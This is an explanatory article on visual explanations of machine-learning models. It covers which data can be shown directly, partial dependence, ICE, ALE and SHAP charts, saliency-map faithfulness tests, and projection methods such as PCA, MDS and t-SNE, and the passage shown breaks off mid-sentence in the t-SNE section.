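# Directly understandable and high-dimensional data in visual explanations of machine-learning models

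## Why can some data be shown as they are and other data not?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by a calculation learned from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The input may be a photograph, a sentence or a row of a spreadsheet, and the output a label, a probability or more text. In between, the model computes other numbers, called internal representations, that its users normally never see. A model can be accurate without anyone understanding how it reaches its answers, so a good deal of research goes into explaining models. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans.

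Many of these interfaces are pictures. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas et al., 2022) surveys 200 papers on visualizing models, and the displays it describes include bar charts, lists and scatter plots. Such displays have to fit on a flat page or screen. A photograph or a line of text can be shown there as it is, but an internal representation is usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Before anyone can look at it, it needs a projection, a method that replaces each list with two or three numbers. Whether the picture is an accurate proxy then depends on the projection as well as on the model.

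### Vectors, dimensions and distance

A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order, and each number is one dimension. Latitude and longitude make a vector of two numbers, which fixes a point on a map. Adding altitude makes it three. Nobody can picture a space with more than three dimensions, but the arithmetic still works, and people who work with models call an item with 1,000 numbers a point in 1,000 dimensions.

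The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 rows of 28 pixels. As the machine-learning researcher Christopher Olah (2014) explains in *Visualizing MNIST*, a number between 0 and 1 gives the darkness of each pixel, and writing the rows one after another turns the image into a vector of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. The distance between two images x and y is Pythagoras' theorem with more terms:

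$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2+(x_2-y_2)^2+\dots+(x_{784}-y_{784})^2}$$

An entirely white and an entirely black image are 28 apart, the square root of 784. Real digits are closer together. In Olah's examples, two similar digits are 4.53 apart and two very different digits are 12.0 apart, less than three times as far. A small distance therefore indicates similar images, but the distances for similar and different pairs differ less than one might expect.

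A simple network for reading these digits passes the 784 pixel values to a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output. Suppose this layer has 100 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel value by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The network then outputs ten numbers, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the largest number. Training adjusts the weights until the answers mostly match the labels on the example images. Even this simple network has 78,400 weights between the pixels and the hidden layer.

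The hidden layer thus produces a list of 100 numbers for each image. *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015) uses a hidden layer of this size as its example and calls the version of the data at each layer a representation. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber et al., 2016) likewise treats a layer's activations, the numbers its neurons output, as an alternative, learned representation of the input.

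### What makes the digit readable

An image of a digit can be shown as it is because each of its 784 pixel values has a known place in a grid of 28 rows and 28 columns. The 400th value, for example, belongs in row 15, column 8. When each cell is shaded by its value, the digit is easy to recognise, whereas nobody would recognise it from the same values printed as one long column of decimals.

The hidden layer describes the same image with about an eighth as many numbers, but nobody can read them. There is no particular reason for the 41st number to be next to the 42nd. Olah notes that two networks can be alike in every way that matters and still have two neurons switched. If the weights move with the neurons, the outputs stay exactly the same. Shading the 100 numbers in a 10 by 10 square could produce something that looks like an image, but any shape in it would only result from how the neurons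 happened to be numbered.

Whether data can be shown as they are therefore depends mainly on whether they have a known layout, and much less on how many numbers they contain. Shuffling the 784 pixels of the digits, in the same order for every image, removes the layout without changing any value. A person looking at the shuffled digits sees noise, but the distance between any two images stays the same, because the formula adds the same 784 squares in a different order. A network of the kind above can learn just as well from the shuffled digits as from the originals.

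*Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, 2007) examines whether a computer can put shuffled pixels back in place without knowing how they were shuffled. The method treats two pixels as close if they tend to change together across many images, whether in the same direction or in opposite ones. It then lays all the pixels out on a plane so that close ones end up near each other. On photographs of objects against cluttered backgrounds, 250 images gave a reasonable layout and 2,000 a very good one, apart from an arbitrary rotation. MNIST needed more images because pixels at the border hardly vary. The method also recovered the arrangement of time and pitch in recordings of blues music.

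This loosens the condition a little, since the layout must either be known already or be discoverable in the data. Le Roux and colleagues found such a layout for images, with two dimensions clearly dominating in their results. They left open whether their method would be useful on other types of data, and there is no guarantee that 100 hidden neurons would also have a two-dimensional layout.

### Sorting the common cases

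Data can be called directly understandable if people already know their layout on a line or a plane and so can read them without any reduction. The table sorts some common cases by this test.

| Item | Numbers in it | Where each number belongs | Can a person read it as it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single probability | 1 | On a scale from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| A curve of hourly temperatures | 24 per day | In order of time | Yes |
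| An image of a digit | 784 | In a row and a column | Yes |
| A text | Varies | In reading order | Yes |
| A row of a five-column table | 5 | Under a column heading | Yes, but a chart of the whole table is harder |
| An output over 1,000 classes | 1,000 | Beside a class name, in no natural order | In part, for instance the five highest values |
| A hidden representation | 100 in the example | Nowhere in particular | No |

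The fifth and sixth rows are harder to classify. Five labelled numbers are easy to read, but showing every pair of five columns in ordinary scatter plots takes ten charts. A model that chooses among 1,000 classes outputs 1,000 numbers. Each has a name, unlike a hidden neuron, but the numbers have no order, and a bar chart of all of them would be too long to take in. There are better options for ten classes. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a display with one vertical axis per digit and one line per image. Each line crosses every axis at the height of the probability that the model gives to that digit. Four lines in the example belong to images that the model rated about equally likely to be a 3 or a 5.

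Some inputs become unreadable as soon as a model processes them, and some data inside a model can be read directly. Many networks turn each word of an input text into a vector of a couple of hundred numbers before doing anything else with it, and that vector is as opaque as any hidden layer. Some image networks, however, keep the arrangement of the picture in their inner layers. Fleuret's lecture handout *Looking at activations* includes one channel of such a layer, a grid of 13 by 13 numbers, which is active where the input contains a human or animal face, so a viewer can see where the face is. The layer has many more channels, though, and their order has no meaning. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, also have readable intermediate data. Wang and colleagues note that these data are splitting criteria and decision rules in tree-based models, and people can read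 such rules.

Whether an item can be shown as it is also depends on the question. A person can tell which digit an image contains by looking at it, but comparing several thousand images one by one to find which resemble one another is impractical, so each image is plotted as a point instead. Olah tried plotting the images by the darkness of two chosen pixels at a time. This separated a few digits but mostly failed, because two pixels out of 784 reveal very little.

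DeepVID, a tool described by Wang and colleagues, shows data both as projected dots and as the original images. It uses a separate network to extract a list of features from each image, then projects those lists onto a plane, with one dot per image. A user can draw a loop around the dots between the clusters of 4s and 9s to see the images themselves and pick out the ones likely to confuse the model. Users need to see the images because the projection creates a plane that nobody knew in advance, so a dot's position doesn't explain itself. Olah notes that the axes of a projected map of words have no real meaning, and that the map is close to useless without some way to see which word each dot stands for.

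### How surveys draw the line

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for any of this, and their surveys cut the material up in different ways.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) bases the choice of chart on the number of features to be displayed, where a feature is one measured property, such as a column of a table. It recommends a histogram or bar chart for one feature and a scatter plot or heat map for two or three. For "more than four features" it recommends "latent space visualization", which means projecting the data onto two or three dimensions. The rule doesn't cover data with exactly four features. It makes sense for spreadsheets, where each extra column makes a chart harder to draw. Taken literally, though, it would also call for projecting a 784-pixel image of a digit, which anyone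 could read by looking at it.

Wang and colleagues sort 143 papers by the type of data that goes into the model: tables, sequences, multi-dimensional arrays, graphs (networks of linked nodes) and mixtures of these. They first tried sorting by input, intermediate and output data, but almost every paper used inputs and outputs, so this only showed which papers also used intermediate data from inside the model. Newcomers can easily misread the term "multi-dimensional array". It includes images, which people can understand directly, and "dimension" refers to the sides of the grid. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit is therefore a two-dimensional array, although the same pixels written as a list form a 784-dimensional vector.

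A third approach ranks data by how well people understand them. Guidotti and colleagues call the table the most understandable format, but add that images and texts are perhaps even easier for the human brain. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) follows them in treating explainability as a matter of degree. Both surveys attribute the difficulty with images and texts to their conversion into vectors, which Guidotti and colleagues say makes the data easier for algorithms to process and less interpretable for humans. This explanation is partly right, but it combines two steps. Flattening an image of a digit into 784 pixel values is harmless, because anyone who knows the row length can restore the image. Once those values are converted into 100 hidden numbers, a person can no longer recover the image by rearranging the numbers.

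Toreini and colleagues also note that high-dimensional data cannot be shown comprehensively, so the data are usually transformed into a two- or three-dimensional space.

### Offert's argument: interpretation before anyone looks

The remedy has a drawback, according to *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017), because a mathematical procedure has already interpreted the model by the time anyone looks at the picture. Offert starts from an everyday notion of understanding, in which people feel they understand a thing when they can see it. To understand a model in this way, they need a picture of it. But models operate in high-dimensional spaces, which correspond to nothing in physical experience, so somebody must first restate the model in human terms, usually in three dimensions or fewer. Offert calls this restatement a "pre-interpretation".

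Offert finds a second layer of pre-interpretation in pictures of what a single neuron responds to. To make one, a program alters an image step by step until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. This alone tends to produce meaningless noise, so researchers add a constraint, known as regularization, that favours natural-looking images. The result shows the neuron's behaviour in terms of things people already recognise, but internal states may have no counterpart among those things. Offert calls such states "non-concepts" and gives the example of a word model that solves analogies. The exact answer to a query can be a point between all the words in the vocabulary, so the model can only return a ranked list of nearby words. The practical advice is to show many images rather than present any single one as the representation of an internal state.

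The first step of the argument is sound for the 100 hidden numbers, but Offert states it too broadly. A digit is also a point in a high-dimensional space, and people can see it without reducing its dimensions. The face-detecting channel is an internal state, and people can look at that too. Olah gives the further example of very small networks, with two or three neurons per layer, whose representations anyone can plot directly. The argument applies where the layout is missing, which is true of most, but not all, of the internal states that researchers want to explain.

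Pre-interpretation does not always determine what people see. Olah projected the internal representations of a network that translates English sentences into French, using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The sentences grouped mainly by their first word, which surprised the people who had made the plot. Olah suggests that this may be because the network was about to produce the first translated word when they recorded the numbers. The choice of t-SNE shaped the picture, as Offert would expect, but it did not dictate the finding.

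## What do one- and two-dimensional explanations show, and what do they hide?

Many explanations of a model need no projection because they use a layout that people already know. This makes the picture easy to read without making the model simpler. A model with twenty input variables depends on all twenty at once, but a curve can show only one of them, so whoever draws it must decide what to do with the other nineteen.

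### Averages and individual curves

The partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, averages over the other variables. To draw one for the variable x₁, pick a value, say 3, and write it into the x₁ column of every row of the data. Leave the other columns alone, run the model on all the altered rows and average the predictions. Then do the same for other values of x₁ and join the points. The horizontal axis is x₁ in its own units and the vertical axis is the average prediction. For a model f and N rows of data, with $x_{C,i}$ standing for all the other variables in row i, the curve is

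$$\hat f_1(x_1)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_1,\,x_{C,i})$$

Suppose the model simply outputs x₁ times x₂. Let x₁ vary evenly between −2 and 2, and let x₂ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever x₁ is. The partial dependence of x₁ is then

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1\cdot 1)+\tfrac12\,(x_1\cdot(-1))=0$$

The plot is a flat line at zero. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that x₁ has no effect, although moving x₁ from 0 to 2 changes every prediction by 2.

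Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves are the separate curves that a partial dependence curve averages. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one curve per row, with the other variables held at that row's values. In the product example, half of the curves rise with a slope of 1 and half fall with a slope of −1.

The same thing happens with models fitted to data. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which one variable raised or lowered the outcome by 5 per unit, depending on the sign of another variable. The partial dependence plot of the fitted model was nearly flat, even though a scatter plot of the raw data clearly showed the relationship. They also fitted a model to Boston house prices. The average curve for the age of the homes declined slightly at most, but some of the ICE curves for individual homes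 rose and others fell, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices.

ICE curves that cross or fan out are a sign of an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another, but they don't identify the other variable. For the Boston data, the researchers had to choose a variable themselves. They coloured the curves by the number of rooms and found that age raised the predicted price where homes were large and lowered it where they were small.

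Plotting the partial dependence of two variables together, as a surface or heat map, would recover the product x₁x₂ exactly. With twenty variables, covering every pair takes 190 maps, and these can still miss interactions among three variables. If the model's output is x₁x₂x₃ and x₃ is also +1 or −1 at random, the map for x₁ and x₂ is zero everywhere.

### Combinations that never occur

Writing one value into every row can also produce rows that make no sense. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives retired children and people who finished high school before they were born as examples of the data that careless shuffling of columns creates. Such rows are out of distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. The model still outputs a number for each of them, and that number counts as much as any other in the average.

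*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how inaccurate partial dependence plots can be when predictors are strongly correlated. The data were 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, and the true response was x₁ + x₂². At x₁ = 0.2, the partial dependence plot of a fitted decision tree averages over all values of x₂, including high values that never occur with such a low x₁. The tree greatly overestimated the response for those combinations, so the curve was much too high. With a neural network and 50 new data sets, the partial dependence curves were often too inaccurate to be useful.

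Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals. For each row, run the model twice, with x₁ at the upper and at the lower edge of the interval that the row already falls in, and take the difference. Average these differences within each interval, then add up the averages from left to right:

$$\hat g(x_1)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x_1)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in \text{interval }k}\big[f(z_k,\,x_{C,i})-f(z_{k-1},\,x_{C,i})\big]$$

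Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of interval k, $n_k$ is the number of rows in it, and $k(x_1)$ is the interval that contains x₁. The last step shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero. The ALE curves for the neural network were close to the truth in all 50 runs. A partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 25 times as many runs of the model as an ALE curve.

The vertical axis takes some care to read, because zero stands for the average and the units are those of the model's output. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026) draws ALE curves for a model of survival times, and the vertical axis shows the contribution to the logarithm of the relative hazard. A rise of 0.7 on that axis means that the predicted hazard roughly doubles.

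Researchers disagree about whether ALE avoids impossible data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* counts it among the affected methods, while Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, maintain that it doesn't require extrapolation outside the training data. ALE does alter rows, but it moves each value only to the edge of its own interval. If the intervals are narrow, the altered row is very similar to a real one, so the objection is weak. The objection is stronger where data are sparse and the intervals have to be wide.

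ALE doesn't help with the product example, however. In every interval, half of the differences are positive and half are equally negative, so the curve is again flat at zero. The two methods give different curves if x₁ and x₂ are correlated. Apley's example is the product of two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, for which partial dependence is still flat but the ALE curve is a parabola proportional to ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley doesn't claim that either curve is right, and argues against reading single-variable curves on their own when interactions are strong.

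### Bars that add up to a prediction

SHAP, a widely used method, explains one prediction at a time and usually appears as a bar chart with one bar per variable. The length of a bar is the amount that the method credits to the variable, and its direction or colour indicates whether the variable pushed the output up or down. The bars add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness. For an input x with bars φ₁, φ₂ and so on, it is

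$$\sum_j \varphi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The amounts are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. In their definition, the values of the variables are revealed one by one, and the model's output is averaged over those still unknown. Each variable gets credit for the change in this average when its value is revealed. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all orders.

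At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the product model outputs 2. Before either input is known, the expected output is 0. Learning that x₁ is 2 leaves it at 0, because x₂ could still be +1 or −1. Learning x₂ then raises it to 2, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x₁ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a credit of 1, so the chart shows two equal bars.

This chart is better than the flat line because x₁ at least has a bar. But a model that outputs x₁/2 + x₂ has the same two bars at this input. The chart doesn't distinguish the two models, although changing x₂ to −1 would lower the product to −2 and the sum only to 0. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, Shapley values divide the effect of any interaction equally among the variables involved.

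Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tries to answer how often this matters in practice. Oh's method compares a variable's effect on its own with its effect in the context of the other values, and labels how the context changes the effect, for instance by amplifying it, switching it off, reversing it or making it redundant. Across several real data sets, 45–57% of pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The exact share depends on the method's thresholds, but the problem is not rare. In a model of medical insurance charges, a single bar for smoking merges the large effect smoking had by itself with an interaction effect that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

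Charts can include interactions, but this makes them harder to read. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool for showing interactions. Participants in its user study found the display of interaction effects the hardest part, even though they were all highly experienced in machine learning.

Readers can also easily mistake a positive bar for advice to increase the variable. At x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −1, the product model outputs 2 and both bars are again +1, but raising x₁ to −1 lowers the output to 1.

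Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and that treat each variable separately when the model is a sum of separate effects. SHAP qualifies, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each variable along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. For reasonably flexible models, a user of such a method can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to a change in one variable, because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves far away, at the baseline. One can produce any attribution by altering the model elsewhere while keeping it fixed around the input.

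The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might work better on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard data sets and moved single variables up and down by as much as 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing about which direction raised the output. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope could do better on tables, but on images they were also no better than guessing. The researchers recommend changing the variable, running the model again and looking at the result instead.

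*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores with measured effects inside a language model. The experimenters artificially strengthened or weakened 116 internal features, which are properties of the input that the model computes, and measured the effects. SHAP scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect and close to zero with its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

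Correlated variables cause problems for bar charts too. Zhu and Apley point out that the most common way of computing Shapley scores relies on the same unrealistic combinations as partial dependence, while versions that avoid them can substantially understate the importance of correlated variables. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof depends on the existence of equally good models that rely on the variables differently.

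### Heat maps and highlighted words

A heat map over an image, also called a saliency map, gives each pixel or patch a score and shows the score as a colour. In the simplest version, the score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, uses an inner layer that keeps the spatial layout of the image. It weights each channel of the layer by its influence on the chosen class, then adds the weighted channels together at each position.

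That sum reduces each cell to one number, though the cell may have hundreds of channels that respond to different things. The map can show that a region of a scan mattered, but not whether it mattered for its brightness, outline or texture. The map is often coarse as well. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), one layer used for Grad-CAM has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate the edges of individual fingers.

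Highlighting words applies the same idea to text. Each word has a score, and a higher score usually means a stronger colour. Some methods select a passage instead. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes rationales, which are short pieces of text that are enough on their own to predict the outcome. Both approaches make interactions between words hard to see. If a review calls a film "not bad", colouring both words doesn't show that "not" reverses "bad".

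### Do the maps track the model?

In the best-known test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the network should change. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values, stayed the same however much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost.

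In a second experiment, networks were trained on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise random answers. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like some of the maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the sanity check depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation picked out the right object and passed. Failing the original check is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove that the method fails in every setting.

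Recent work mostly uses deletion tests, in which researchers remove an image's patches in order, starting with the highest score, and record the model's confidence after each removal. If the map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the model relies on, confidence should fall quickly and the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test instead adds the patches back to an empty or blurred image.

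Deletion scores depend heavily on how patches are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heat-map methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans, with 116 scans in the test set. They removed patches in two ways, by painting them black and by attention masking, which stops the network from using a patch at all. The table gives the deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better.

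| Order of removal | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method looks about as good as a random order. Poolpol and colleagues think this is because the black patches are out of distribution, like the impossible rows in a partial dependence plot, so confidence drops wherever the patches are placed. With attention masking, all the methods beat the random order and two are clearly ahead. Most of the maps had highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, so judging them by eye would not have revealed these differences. The classifier was right only 57% of the time across three classes, and the ranking of methods might differ for a stronger one.

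Heat maps can do well on such tests. For the sign-language model, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave a score of 0.081 over 200 images, compared with 0.211 for a random order, and the maps collapsed when the experimenters randomised the upper part of the network. This is good evidence that the model relies on the region of the hand, but it doesn't show which aspect of the hand the model uses.

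Checking whether a map covers the right object is simpler, but it doesn't test whether the map shows the evidence the model used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people can mark where a target is in an image but can't mark in advance what evidence the model uses. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map will highlight the water and score poorly on this test.

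### What people learn from them

A faithful picture could still be unhelpful. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations European data-protection law requires, experts called a SHAP plot "somewhat useful", "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". Some thought plain text would serve consumers better.

Studies of language models give some support for text explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares word scores, put into sentences, with reasons that the model writes itself. It tests whether each explanation helps to predict the model's answer to an altered input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that written reasons help substantially more in comparisons of this kind. It also warns that a language model acting as the reader can make its prediction without using the explanation, so these results are weak evidence about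 people.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study with human readers. The researchers showed 200 participants jagged curves with a heat map on top and asked which of two classes an AI would choose. They simulated the AI, so they knew its rule was to choose class A if there was a peak somewhere in the curve and class B if there was a valley. The heat map showed participants where to look, but they had to work out for themselves which shapes mattered. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, followed by 20 without.

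One group saw the heat map in exactly the right place, while the others saw it shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. The groups predicted the AI correctly 69%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, but the two lower groups did clearly worse than the group with correct maps.

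Even 69% is low for a perfect heat map and such a simple rule. The average combines people who worked it out with people who stayed near chance. Of the 51 participants with correct maps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Across all groups, another 23 participants described only the highlighting when the researchers asked what pattern the AI used.

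Every group in the study saw a heat map, so the study can't show how much more the correct maps helped than no map would have. It does show that people are poor judges of their own understanding. The group with the least accurate maps made predictions that were barely better than chance, yet 37% of its members agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

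## How do projection methods turn many dimensions into two?

A hidden representation has no known layout, so a projection has to create one, and it can't keep everything. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps as much of the overall spread of the data as it can, and multidimensional scaling (MDS) does the same for the distances between items. Two newer and popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, mainly preserve which items are close neighbours.

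### Principal component analysis

PCA looks for the angle from which a cloud of points casts its widest shadow. Take a table of pupils' marks in algebra, geometry and drawing. The first step, centring, subtracts the average of each column from every value in it, so that 0 means an average mark. The next step is to calculate the covariance of each pair of columns a and b over the n pupils:

$$\operatorname{cov}(a,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,b_i$$

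The covariance is positive if pupils with high marks in one subject tend to have high marks in the other. The covariance of a column with itself is its variance, which measures how widely the marks spread. Suppose the results, in the order algebra, geometry, drawing, are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}3.5&2.5&0\\2.5&3.5&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Marks in algebra and geometry tend to rise and fall together, and drawing marks have no covariance with either. The total variance is 3.5 + 3.5 + 3 = 10.

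A direction in this three-dimensional space is a list w of three weights whose squares add up to 1. A pupil's coordinate along it is the weighted sum of the three marks, and the variance of these coordinates is $w^\top C\,w$. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes the search for the best directions. Choose the direction with the largest variance, then the one with the largest variance among all directions perpendicular to it, and continue until there are as many directions as columns. These are the principal components. For the marks they are:

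| Component | Weighted sum | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 × algebra + 0.71 × geometry | 6 | 60% |
| Second | drawing | 3 | 30% |
| Third | 0.71 × algebra − 0.71 × geometry | 1 | 10% |

In the language of linear algebra, the directions are the eigenvectors of C and the variances are its eigenvalues, written λ. The picture plots the first component against the second and drops the rest. With p columns, the share of variance it keeps is

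$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_p}=\frac{6+3}{6+3+1}=90\%$$

The missing 10% can still matter for individual pupils. A pupil who is 2 marks above average in algebra, average in geometry and 1 mark above average in drawing gets a dot at (1.41, 1). A pupil with the algebra and geometry marks swapped gets the same dot, although the two pupils are 2.83 apart in the original space. The picture therefore doesn't show whether a pupil is better at algebra or geometry.

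The most widely used way to compute PCA, according to *Dimension reduction techniques for the integrative analysis of multi-omics data*, is singular value decomposition (SVD). It finds all the directions together by splitting the centred table X into a product of three matrices, $X=UDV^\top$. The columns of V hold the weights, and UD holds the new coordinates of every item. D contains one singular value per component, equal to $\sqrt{n\lambda}$, where n is the number of items and $\lambda$ is the component's variance. For 100 pupils the singular values would be 24.5, 17.3 and 10. SVD gives the same picture as working from the covariance matrix, but doesn't require calculating that matrix.

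PCA assumes that large variance is interesting and small variance is not. Shlens illustrates this with a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras that each record two coordinates. This gives six numbers at every moment, although the ball only moves back and forth along one line. If the cameras are reasonably good, the direction with the most variance matches the ball's motion, and the variance in the other five directions is noise.

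The assumption is less safe when the columns have different units. If the school marked drawing out of 200 instead of 20, its variance would rise from 3 to 300. Drawing would become the first component, and the picture would keep 306/307 of the variance, or 99.7%, without being more informative about the pupils. Analysts therefore often divide each column by its standard deviation before projecting, which gives every column a variance of 1.

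PCA often keeps far less than 90% of the variance in real data sets. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, projected 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each turned into 768 numbers by a language model. The first two components kept 6.6% of the variance. For 3,450 human genomes they kept 5.8%, and for 23,800 cells from mouse brains 49.1%, after some preparation of the data. No other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more variance than PCA.

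### Multidimensional scaling

MDS starts from the distances between items and doesn't need the original columns at all. Write $d_{ij}$ for the original distance between items i and j, and $y_i$ for the position of item i's dot. The program places the dots somewhere, measures how badly the distances in the picture match the original ones, and moves the dots to reduce the mismatch until it can't improve further. The usual measure of mismatch is the stress:

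$$\text{stress}=\sum_{i<j}\big(d_{ij}-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\big)^2$$

The two pupils who shared a dot in the PCA picture would add 2.83² = 8 to this sum. An MDS program would move them apart unless that increased the errors for other pairs by more than it reduced the error for this pair.

MDS comes in several versions. De Bodt and colleagues explain that classical MDS has an exact solution and, for ordinary straight-line distances, gives the same result as PCA. Non-metric MDS can also stretch or compress the scale of the original distances, as long as their order stays the same. It suits data such as people's ratings of similarity, where the order means more than the amounts.

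Because the errors are squared, large distances dominate the stress. An error of 10% adds 4 to the stress for a pair 20 apart, but only 0.04 for a pair 2 apart. An MDS picture can therefore have the overall arrangement right while mixing up close neighbours. Sammon mapping, a version from 1969, divides each squared error by the original distance to give short distances more weight. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) object in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that this gives too much weight to extremely close pairs, where a tiny error adds a lot to the total.

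A more serious difficulty is that points in high-dimensional data tend to be about equally far apart, and two dimensions can't reproduce so many nearly equal distances. When de Bodt and colleagues applied MDS to the Wikipedia paragraphs, they got a fuzzy cloud with no useful structure. With the human genomes, they got a disc in which the populations were only weakly separated.

### t-SNE

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on reproducing distances. It turns them into affinities, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for everything else, and then looks for a picture with similar affinities.

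The affinity $p_{j|i}$ is the probability that item i would pick item j as its neighbour, if the chance of picking an item fell off with distance along a bell curve centred on i:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

The width of the bell curve is σᵢ. Suppose there are only three other items, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from item i. With σᵢ = 1, the three exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each by this sum gives the middle column of the table, and the same calculation with σᵢ = 2 gives the right-hand column.

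| Distance from item i | Affinity with σᵢ = 1 | Affinity with σᵢ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| **Perplexity** | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The perplexity in the last row is roughly the number of neighbours that count:

$$\text{Perp}(P_i)=2^{H(P_i)},\qquad H(P_i)=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If all three items had an affinity of 1/3, the perplexity would be 3. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole data set, typically between 5 and 50, and the program finds the width that produces it for each item. In the example, a perplexity of 2 would need a width of about 1.16. Items in crowded regions get narrow curves and isolated items get wide ones, so t-SNE largely discards differences in density in the original data.

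The two affinities of a pair usually differ, because i may be j's nearest neighbour without j being i's. The program averages them and divides by the number of items:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this form so that an outlier, which is unlikely to be picked as a neighbor of any other item, still has some influence on where its dot goes.

For the picture, t-SNE calculates affinities with a different curve, a Student t-distribution:

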